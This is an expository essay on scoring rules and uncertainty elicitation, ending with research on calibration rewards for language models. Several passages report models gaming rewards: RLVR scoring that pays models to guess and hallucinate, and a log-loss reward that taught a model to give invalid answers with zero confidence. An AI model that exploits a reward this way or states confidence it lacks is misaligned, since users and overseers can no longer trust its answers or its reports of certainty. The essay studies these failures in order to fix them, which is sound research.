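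Jason Konek proposes a family of scores instead of one score meant to suit every belief. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) describes these scores as based on the Hurwicz criterion, which averages the best and worst cases with a fixed weight. A simple example shows the drawback. Suppose the loss is 75% of the Brier loss of the candidate probability closest to the outcome plus 25% of that of the farthest. Reporting [0.25, 0.75] then gives a loss of 0.19 however the coin lands, while [0.5, 0.5] and [0, 1] both give 0.25. Someone who is sure that the coin is fair and someone who has no idea should therefore both report [0.25, 0.75]. The width of the report depends on the designer's choice of weight, much as reported uncertainty depends on the penalty weight in evidential deep learning.

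Another approach is to study which ordinary forecasts a person with a set of probabilities would be willing to make. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, show that this depends on the person's decision rule. The table gives the forecasts the person would accept under the Brier score.

| Candidate probabilities | Best for at least one candidate | No rival is better for every candidate | Smallest worst-case loss |
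|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 or 3/4 | 1/4 or 3/4 | Anything from 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Anything from 0.6 to 0.8 | Anything from 0.6 to 0.8 | Anything from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 |

The middle row could describe a coin found outside a factory that makes only these two types. If a person accepts any forecast that is best for some candidate, a list of every forecast they accept would reveal their exact set of candidates. But the Brier score applies to only one of those forecasts, so it doesn't reward a complete list.

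The last column also shows why cautious decisions reveal so little. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), discussed by Singh and colleagues, score a set through the decision of a user who guards against the worst case. Their score is proper but not strictly proper. With the Brier score, such a user acts on a probability of 50% whenever the interval contains 50%, so a report of 40% to 60% gets the same loss as a report of 0% to 100%.

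Singh and colleagues obtain a strictly proper score by involving the user and adding some randomness. They first show that little is possible without the user if an honest report must do at least as well as any other under every candidate probability. For a forecaster who reports [0, 1], the candidates include certain heads and certain tails, so this report must have the lowest loss however the coin lands. Any other forecaster could then get that loss by reporting [0, 1] too, so the score can be proper only if all reports have the same loss, apart from extra penalties when something happens that the forecaster reported as impossible.

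In their solution, the user tells the forecaster how they will choose at random a way of turning the interval into a single probability. Suppose the user draws a weight $\lambda$ evenly from 0 to 1 and acts on $(1-\lambda)a' + \lambda b'$ when the report is $[a', b']$. The forecaster pays the Brier loss of that number. Singh and colleagues assume that the forecaster uses the same $\lambda$ to turn their true interval $[a, b]$ into a probability when they work out their expected loss. Averaged over $\lambda$, a false report then adds

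$$\tfrac13\left[(a'-a)^2 + (a'-a)(b'-b) + (b'-b)^2\right],$$

which is zero only if both endpoints are honest.

This makes the forecaster less independent, because they have to adopt the user's attitude to ambiguity anew for each draw. A forecaster who always judges bets by the midpoint of their own interval does best by reporting the midpoint as both endpoints. A network in training is in the same position. Its average loss depends on the outcomes that occur, and their frequency does not change with $\lambda$, so the network learns to report that frequency as both endpoints. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work, and this obstacle seems serious.

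### Forecasting one's own later estimate

A person with belief B, that the coin has two heads or two tails, expects a single toss to change their mind completely, while someone with belief A, that the coin is certainly fair, expects no change. In Chambers and Lambert's pass-fail example, a person's choice between a sure payment and a later bet can reveal such expectations.

In the coin example, the forecaster states a probability of heads, watches one toss, and then states a new probability for the next toss. The Brier score can reward honesty about both probabilities by scoring each against the second toss. Before the first toss, we also offer the forecaster a choice between a sure payment and the right to bet on the second toss after seeing the first, which pays $10 if the bet is correct.

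| Belief | New estimate after a head | New estimate after a tail | Value of the right to bet | Expected Brier loss on the second toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: certainly fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | $5.00 | 0.25 |
| B: two heads or two tails | 1 | 0 | $10.00 | 0 |
| C: every bias equally likely | 2/3 | 1/3 | $6.67 | 0.22 |

A sure payment of $6 separates A from the others, and one of $7 separates B from C. To find the exact value, we can ask for the smallest sure payment the forecaster would accept and draw an offer at random between $5 and $10. The forecaster receives the offer if it is at least the stated amount, and otherwise keeps the right to bet. Honesty is best because the answer affects only which of the two they get, not the size of the offer. Chambers and Lambert generalise this idea by paying people as if they had chosen from a menu drawn at random from a rich collection of such menus.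 Their method works for any number of rounds.

The value of the right to bet gives the epistemic variance $v$. If the mean is 1/2, the new estimate after a head is $1/2 + 2v$, so the right is worth $5 + 20v$ dollars. The method recovers the variance because the forecaster learns from one toss and the experimenter pays according to the other. If the forecaster had to bet without seeing the first toss, the right would be worth $5 under all three beliefs.

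The method works even if the experimenter never sees the first toss, so it can be used when the signal is private, such as a doctor's impression from examining a patient. But the signal has to be about the coin's bias. Suppose a forecaster knows that the coin is fair and expects to see how the final toss lands before betting. They value the right to bet at $10, as someone with belief B does, although they have no epistemic uncertainty about the coin. If the signal is unrelated to the coin, even someone with belief B values the right at only $5. The report measures how much the forecaster expects to learn from a particular signal, which may be more or less than their epistemic uncertainty.

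Chambers and Lambert warn in a 2021 *Econometrica* paper that scoring a person's forecast of their later estimate against the later estimate itself would give them a reason to manipulate the later report. Someone with belief B could predict that they will still say 50%, and then say 50% after seeing a head. They would lose on the score for the second toss but get full marks for the forecast.

### Predicting one's own loss

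A model's average loss is at least something that single outcomes reveal. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, train a second model to predict how large the first model's loss will be on a given input. If $e(x)$ is the predicted loss and $a(x)$ is an estimate of the loss that even perfect knowledge would leave, their measure of epistemic uncertainty is

$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x).$$

The irreducible part of the Brier score is $\theta(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the true probability. Subtracting it leaves the squared error of the reported probability.

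This improves on ensembles by including errors that every member shares. For the numbered coins that a logistic model cannot fit, $u$ is 0.16, while an ensemble of such models reports almost no epistemic uncertainty. Lahlou and colleagues show a similar failure in a Gaussian process, which reported far too little uncertainty in a gap between its training points. Their second model, trained on the actual errors, reported more uncertainty there.

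The difficulty is the term $a(x)$. For a model that says 50% about every coin, $e(x)$ is the same for the bag of fair coins as for the bag of two-headed and two-tailed ones, so everything that distinguishes the bags has to come from $a(x)$. Lahlou and colleagues consider three cases:

- The outcomes contain no randomness, so $a(x)$ is zero. This holds in their experiments on searching for the maximum of a fixed function.
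- Someone can observe several independent outcomes for the same input, as when a laboratory repeats an assay. The variance among the repeats, with the usual correction for a small sample, then estimates $a(x)$.
- No estimate is available, so they set $a(x)$ to zero and treat the whole predicted loss as a pessimistic stand-in for epistemic uncertainty.

They need fresh data to train the second model, because the first model's errors on its own training data would be too small. When a system gathers data over time, they record the first model's error on each new point before training on it. They also give the second model information about the current training set, such as how many similar inputs it contains, and think this addresses the criticism of second-order learning by Bengs and colleagues. This information helps the second model adjust as the first one improves, but it does not supply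 $a(x)$.

#### When a second model can do better

A probability already implies a prediction of its own loss. Under the Brier score, a model that reports $r$ should expect to lose $r(1-r)$. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, ask when a separate loss predictor can improve on this self-estimate. For an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1, the error of the self-estimate is

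$$(y-r)^2 - r(1-r) = (y-r)(1-2r).$$

So, unless $r$ is 1/2, predicting that the loss will differ from the self-estimate means predicting that the outcome will differ on average from $r$. Anyone who can do that has found cases where the model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low.

Suppose a model reports a 70% chance of heads for every coin in a bag. Half the coins have scratches and land heads 90% of the time, and the rest land heads 50% of the time. The model's self-estimate of its loss is 0.21 for every coin, which is right on average. A loss predictor that uses the scratches can do better by predicting 0.13 for scratched coins and 0.29 for the others. But the model could use the same scratches to correct its probabilities to 90% and 50%.

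Gollakota and colleagues connect this to multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. More exactly, they take a class of tests $c$, each of which gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, and define the multicalibration error as the largest value of $|\mathbb{E}[(y-r)\,c]|$. A loss predictor's advantage is the amount by which it lowers the mean squared error in predicting the loss, which is 0.0064 for the scratched coins. Their main theorem states that, for a suitable class of tests,

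$$\tfrac12(\text{largest advantage}) \le \text{multicalibration error} \le \sqrt{\text{largest advantage}},$$

where the right-hand side allows a slightly larger class of loss predictors than the left. The tests depend on what the loss predictor can see. If it sees only the reported probability, an advantage reveals ordinary miscalibration. If it sees the input as well, an advantage reveals miscalibration in some subgroup that the input identifies.

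They tested the link on records of credit defaults, with 13 subgroups, and of a bank's marketing campaign, with 15. Loss predictors gained most over models with a high calibration error in some subgroup, such as naive Bayes classifiers. The predictors gained almost nothing over logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were already well calibrated.

The result is a problem for networks that output both a prediction and an estimate of their own loss. If the loss estimate is much better than the self-estimate at the end of training, the prediction could have been better too, and otherwise the extra output adds little. Gollakota and colleagues say the loss estimate may still help during training by showing where the prediction is wrong. It can also help when it uses information the original model lacked. For example, a hospital might combine an X-ray model it bought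 with its own patients' histories.

The factor $1-2r$ is zero at 50%, so the Brier loss there is 1/4 whatever happens. A model that assigns a 50% chance of heads to coins that all have two heads therefore predicts its own loss perfectly. Another loss that does depend on the outcome at 50% would expose that mistake, because the coins always land heads. It would not expose any mistake in the bag of two-headed and two-tailed coins if nothing visible distinguishes them. In that case the model is calibrated in every subgroup it can recognize, and it can predict its total loss exactly without being able to tell how much of it is epistemic.

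### Deciding whether to gather more evidence

An interval is most useful when a decision depends on a threshold. If a doctor treats patients whose risk exceeds 30%, a range of 40% to 60% is enough to justify treatment, while a range of 10% to 60% is a reason to order another test. The width has to come from something other than a score on single outcomes, such as repeated measurements or a defensible prior.

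Of the three reports, the forecast of one's own later estimate is the most direct guide to whether a particular test is worth running. In the betting example, a bet without more evidence is worth $5. Seeing one toss first adds nothing to that value for someone with belief A, $1.67 for someone with belief C and $5 for someone with belief B. These figures apply only to that signal and that bet. Under belief B, a second toss would add nothing, because the first already shows which type of coin it is.

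A predicted loss is enough for deciding when a model should decline to answer, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether the case was ambiguous or the model was ignorant. Gollakota and colleagues also mention passing difficult inputs to a stronger model and collecting more data where the loss is high. Predicted loss can mislead in these uses because it combines ambiguity with ignorance. If a hospital chooses which X-rays to send to specialists for labeling by predicted loss alone, it may spend much of the budget on scans that no specialist can read. Lahlou and colleagues accept ranking inputs this way only where there is no reason to think that the irreducible part of the loss varies much between them.

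## What does a calibration reward teach a language model about its own knowledge?

Many questions that people ask a language model have only one right answer. For example, the answer to "In what year did Marie Curie win her first Nobel Prize?" is 1903. Suppose a model answers this question and a reliable grader marks the answer. The true probability that the grader accepts it is 1 if the model wrote 1903 and 0 if it wrote 1911, the year of her second prize. The probability is always either 0 or 1, although the model may not know which.

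The model is like someone whose coin has either two heads or two tails. Its second-order distribution can put weight only on $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$, where $\theta$ is now the true probability that this answer is correct. If the weight on 1 is $m$, the mean is $m$ and the total uncertainty divides into

$$\underbrace{m(1-m)}_{\text{epistemic variance}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

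The model's stated confidence therefore determines its whole belief distribution. A score on a single outcome cannot distinguish beliefs with the same mean, but that limitation doesn't matter here because different beliefs always have different means. A model that states 70% confidence has in effect also reported an epistemic variance of 0.21. If 70% is its actual confidence, reporting 70% is the only way to maximize its expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule for correctness.

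The same holds under the population standard. If a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, the true probabilities in that group, which are each 0 or 1, have a variance of exactly 0.21, so a calibrated model is automatically second-order calibrated. Johnson and colleagues' weak baseline, which counted all of a classifier's uncertainty as epistemic, fails on ambiguous photographs but would be correct for these answers.

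The score doesn't show whether a question has one fixed answer, and the argument fails if several answers are acceptable or the grader makes mistakes. It also matters whether the model states its confidence before or after its answer. Suppose it states its confidence first and then writes 1903 or 1911 with equal probability. Even someone who knows the answer is 1903 would give it a 50% chance of being right, so some of the uncertainty is aleatoric. Finally, the confidence applies to only one answer, so a model that is 40% sure of 1903 may put the other 60% on 1911 or spread it over a dozen years.

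Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) write in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once the model has answered, the objective probability of success is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain. For example, a model may know every rule of arithmetic and still be unsure of a long product. More computation would remove that uncertainty without any new facts.

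### Why ordinary rewards pay for guessing

Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) to train models to reason. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that earned higher rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why this scoring rewards guessing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so any answer that might be right beats abstaining. Under this scoring, someone who has no idea of a stranger's birthday should still name a date, because a 1 in 365 chance of being right is better than none. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only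 if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026), Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on public benchmarks, which developers want their models to do well on. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

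Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, does not have this flaw, because it uses the log loss, a strictly proper score. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model's probabilities above some threshold were too high or too low as a group, rescaling them would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make that change should therefore end up roughly calibrated. In charts they reprint, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

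But even a calibrated pretrained model states falsehoods. If it is unsure of a birthday, it may spread its probability over many dates, but any date it writes looks equally certain to the reader. For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20%, we should expect errors on at least about 20% of such facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can avoid these errors by declining to answer.

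To make declining worthwhile, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence target $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75% they give a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model's choice reveals only which side of the target its confidence is on. To learn the confidence itself, we could repeat the test with every possible target or ask the model for a number.

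### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues ask for the number. In their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

The RLCR reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' penalties. If we multiply their score by $1-t$, where $t$ is the confidence target, a correct answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$. This rescaling doesn't change how confident a model must be for answering to be worthwhile. If we then draw $t$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and count the answer only when $q$ exceeds $t$, a correct answer earns $q - q^2/2$ on average and a wrong one loses $q^2/2$. Both are half the corresponding RLCR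 reward.

It might seem that a model could do well under RLCR by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in them. To see why it can't, suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected Brier score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting confidence $q = p$, whichever answer it gives. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The table compares this reward with others, assuming honest confidence reports in each case.

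| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness only | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus log loss | Minus Brier score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the log loss, if a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward for giving it is −0.19. Writing nonsense and stating zero confidence gets 0, which is higher than the expected reward for the best answer until that answer has about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite weight on correctness removes this problem completely, because the log loss has no upper limit. But a larger weight does shrink it. If correctness counts ten times as much, nonsense gets a higher expected reward only when the best answer has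 less than about a 0.01% chance of being right.

They tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, or it could give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the log loss, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right. Training with the Brier score made it right 34% of the time and almost perfectly calibrated. Because the next draw is random, the model's confidence reflects both its uncertainty about the distribution and the randomness of the draw, as it would for a coin. On real questions, the log loss did not drive the model to invalid answers in this way, and it did only slightly worse than the Brier score.

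Dropping the correctness term did more damage. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with RLVR and rewarded it only for a good Brier score. Its accuracy fell to zero, as expected from the last column of the table. They prevented this by applying the reward to the analysis and the confidence but not to the answer.

A drawback of the Brier version is that it gives less reward for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0% to 10% adds 0.1 to an ordinary correctness reward but only 0.01 to the RLCR reward. Raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.1 to the ordinary reward and 0.19 to the RLCR reward.

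### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that each require information from two paragraphs. The model got eight paragraphs with each question. These included both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest. Leaving out a necessary paragraph removes evidence without changing the right answer, so the uncertainty it adds is epistemic. In a separate experiment, they trained the model on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers.

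They sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and measured calibration error over those groups. The table gives results on questions similar to those in training and on five or six other sets, which cover trivia, science, common sense and either maths or HotpotQA.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
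| None (prompted only) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths, RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, RLVR plus a second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

(The second model is another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which learns to predict whether the first one's answers are correct.)

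RLCR training removed nearly all of the model's overconfidence on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the model's stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average. RLCR rewards calibration only on the training questions, so nothing guarantees that the model will be calibrated on others.

A model can also have a low calibration error when its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model got about 62% of HotpotQA answers right and attached 62% confidence to every answer, it would have almost no calibration error, and its Brier score would be about $0.62 \times 0.38 = 0.24$. The RLVR model scored 0.37 and the RLCR model 0.21. By this estimate, a model could gain about five-sixths of the improvement just by learning how often it is right overall. The remainder comes from telling good answers from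 bad ones.

The RLCR model learned to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones somewhat. It used a wide range of confidences, and a randomly chosen correct answer had a 69% chance of receiving a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance, called the AUROC, would be 50% for a model that ranked its answers at random. The RLVR model, which was nearly always close to certain, got 50%.

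But the RLVR model still had the information. The average probability it gave to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 72%, slightly better than the RLCR model's stated confidence. This suggests that RLCR taught the model to state, on a sensible scale, information that ordinary training leaves in its probabilities. On the other sets of questions, the RLCR model did better, with an AUROC of 68% compared with 60%.

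Two further tests separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the extra reasoning. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the gain, although the analysis also helps.

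Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. This reward should teach a model only whether its confidence is above 50%. When they made the trained model answer every question and state a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31.

The benefit of RLCR varied between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an error of 0.09 after RLCR, compared with 0.38 after RLVR. The difference was smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, which had an error of 0.23 after RLCR and 0.36 after RLVR.

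When a question has one right answer, a model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct one. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 100%. On unfamiliar questions they were often higher, so the model sometimes expressed high confidence in two answers that could not both be right. Its totals were still closer to 100% than the RLVR model's.

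### Supervised training on confidence

Reinforcement learning is not essential for teaching calibrated confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let the model answer, check the answer, and then train the model directly on the word that expresses its confidence. Just before writing that word, the model has a probability $w_i$ for each whole percentage $i$ from 0 to 100. The loss averages the Brier score over these possible reports:

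$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i \left(c - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected loss is $p(1-p)$ plus the average squared distance between the stated percentage and $p$. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to $p$. Evidential classifiers collapse to a single point for the same reason, but the collapse does no harm here because the spread across percentages only determines which number the model writes.

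Training applies the loss after the answer has been generated, so the model gains nothing from deliberately choosing a bad one. The method also needs little data and compute. Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one answer to each, in four minutes on four graphics processors. The table gives calibration errors before and after training for three small models.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Four other sets, before | Four other sets, after |
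|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Qwen2.5-7B remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it was trained on. A proper loss determines which report is best, but training may not find that report, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data, the architecture and the course of optimisation all matter. RLCR reached an error of 0.03 with another version of the same model, but it used ten times as many questions and a different set-up, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is better in general.

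Li and colleagues also trained Llama to state its confidence in answers written by GPT-4o, a larger model. Llama's average calibration error over the five sets was 0.10, while GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers had an error of 0.16. The loss rewards a model for predicting correctness well, whether the answers are its own or another model's.

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, choose direct training for small models that sort documents. They argue that when the right labels are known, direct training has the same optimum as a calibration reward and avoids the random variation that reinforcement learning adds. This variation arises because reinforcement learning samples reports and gives each one a single reward, whereas ConfTuner's loss covers all 101 possible reports at once. But reinforcement learning has the advantage of being able to improve the answers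 and the reports together.

### RL-ARC and the limits of transfer

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. Their model states two numbers, a confidence $a$ in its answer and a confidence $r$ in its reasoning. They start from the RLCR reward for the answer and subtract a further penalty:

- $0.4\,(a-r)^2$ if the answer is correct, which discourages high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning
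- $0.15\,r^2$ if the answer is wrong, which discourages confidence in the reasoning behind it

The new reward is no longer strictly proper. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 47% confidence in the answer and 34% in its reasoning. The best stated confidence in the answer is always slightly too low, by at most about three percentage points.

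Lee and Lee trained each model on maths problems, then tested it on six sets of maths questions and six of other questions. They also ran RLCR and *Behavioral Calibration*, another recent method, which combines the confidences a model states throughout its reasoning.

| Model and training | Accuracy, maths | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
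| Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Behavioral Calibration | 54.8% | 0.23 | 47.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLVR | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, Behavioral Calibration | 66.0% | 0.17 | 51.4% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

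RL-ARC has the lowest calibration error in every comparison and recovers most of the accuracy that RLCR lost with the older model. RL-ARC improves on RLCR much less than RLCR improved on RLVR.

The older model trained with RLCR was well calibrated on maths problems like those it was trained on, but much less so on easier ones. On held-out problems from the training collection, it was right 66% of the time and had a calibration error of only 0.03. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, it was right 90% of the time but had an error of 0.24. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.10 of that error, because only a tenth of the answers were wrong, so the model's confidence must have been far too low on many problems. The RLVR model, which almost always reports near-total confidence, had an error of 0.10 on the same problems. Damani and colleagues noticed a similar effect on a set of common-sense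 questions, where accuracy was about 90% and so roughly matched the RLVR model's usual high confidence.

The RLCR model seems to have learned a level of confidence that suits its training problems and applied it to easier ones. A control experiment by Lee and Lee supports this interpretation. After RL-ARC training, they randomly shuffled the older model's stated confidences among its answers, which removes any connection between a confidence and its answer. On the unfamiliar questions, shuffling raised the calibration error from 0.16 to 0.19 and the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.27.

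Lee and Lee correctly conclude that the gains do not come only from a flatter spread of confidences, but the differences are small. The shuffled confidences still had a slightly better Brier score than RLCR's real ones, at 0.28. The AUROC on these questions was 54%, close to chance, so the older model had become less overconfident on unfamiliar questions without learning much about which answers to doubt. Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 69%, which suggests that a stronger model has more self-knowledge for the reward to bring out.

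### Commercial models

The models in these training experiments have seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models, all older than the leading ones of late 2026, on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model picks one of four options and gives the probability that its choice is right.

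The main measure is the Brier score, which reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Picking an answer at random and stating 25% confidence gives a score of 0.1875. For comparison, the last column below gives the score each model would get by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with one fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
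| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models' confidence was clearly a good guide to which of their answers were right. Gemini had more right answers, but Claude gained more from varying its confidence. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, gained the most. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence, even though all five were right more than half the time.

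The design makes it fairly easy for a model to gain by varying its confidence, because nearly all the models could do the calculations and none had any way to determine the colour of the kiosk. A model can therefore set its confidence largely by recognising the type of question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also found that more reasoning generally helped. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort.

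## What happens when a question has several acceptable answers?

When an answer is definitely right or wrong, a model's stated confidence captures its whole belief about that answer, but many requests are less clear-cut. Suppose a model replies "Paris" half the time and "Rome" half the time. If it was asked to name a European capital, both replies are good and the model may know everything relevant. If it was asked for the capital of Italy, it is missing a fact.

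Having several right answers does not by itself bring back the limit on single outcomes. If a reliable grader accepts every European capital, it is certain to accept "Paris", so a calibration reward still favours a report of 100%. The limit returns when even someone who knew everything about the case could not be sure of the outcome. For example, the model may have to predict which reply a person would give, what the writer of an ambiguous question meant, how a chance event will turn out, or whether a grader will approve when graders disagree. As with a coin, a report of 50% could then mean either that the model knows the probability is 50% or that it does not know the probability.

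### Where a second outcome could come from

| Task | Repeated outcome | Can we get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the reply to an open request | A second expert's reply | Yes, at the cost of the expert's time |
| Guessing what an ambiguous question means | What another person who typed the same words meant | Sometimes, for common questions |
| Forecasting a chance event | The same event, run again | Only in a simulation |
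| Predicting a verdict when graders disagree | A second grader's verdict | Yes |

Disputed grades are the easiest case to handle because the verdicts of two separately chosen graders are like two tosses of the same coin. A developer can also ask the model for the probability that both graders will approve its answer, and score that report. However, running one AI grader twice does not replace having a second person grade the answer.

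Two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate the variance, but estimating the entropy takes more. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) treats the entropy of the annotators' labels as the true ambiguity of a text. If graders are equally likely to accept or reject an answer, the true entropy is 1 bit. But the entropy of three graders' verdicts averages only 0.69 bits, because all three agree by chance a quarter of the time.

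When a question is ambiguous, the model can ask the user what they meant. The reply settles the meaning for that user, so nobody has to find out how common each meaning is.

### Why more samples do not help

Many measures of a language model's uncertainty start by asking it the same question several times. The answers come from the model's own distribution $p$, so taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of its spread but doesn't show how far $p$ is from the true distribution of answers, $p^*$.

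Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, use the expected log loss to separate the two:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If people also name Paris and Rome equally often when they choose a European capital, the model's distribution matches theirs, and all 1 bit of its uncertainty is aleatoric. For the capital of Italy, $p^*$ assigns probability 1 to Rome, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is $-\log_2 \tfrac12 = 1$ bit. Here "epistemic" means the model's error on one question, whether or not the model detects it.

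Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula applied to $p$ alone can separate the two parts. For any $p$ over $K$ answers, the true distribution might be $p$ itself, so the error would be zero. It might also put all the probability on the least likely answer under $p$. That answer has a probability of at most $1/K$ under $p$, so the error would be at least $\log K$.

How widely a model spreads its probability across answers is a much better guide to its error when only one answer is right. A model split evenly between two answers then has an error of at least 1 bit, whichever answer is right. Confidence in one answer is weaker evidence of a low error, because a model may repeat a wrong answer every time, but Tomov and colleagues show that this can't happen too often if the average log loss is low. For example, suppose a model puts at least 99% on one answer for 80% of questions, and its average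 loss is 0.5 nats (natural-log units). Each confident mistake has a loss of at least 4.6 nats, so at most about 14% of the confident answers can be wrong. This guarantee depends on the average loss, which someone has to measure on questions with known answers.

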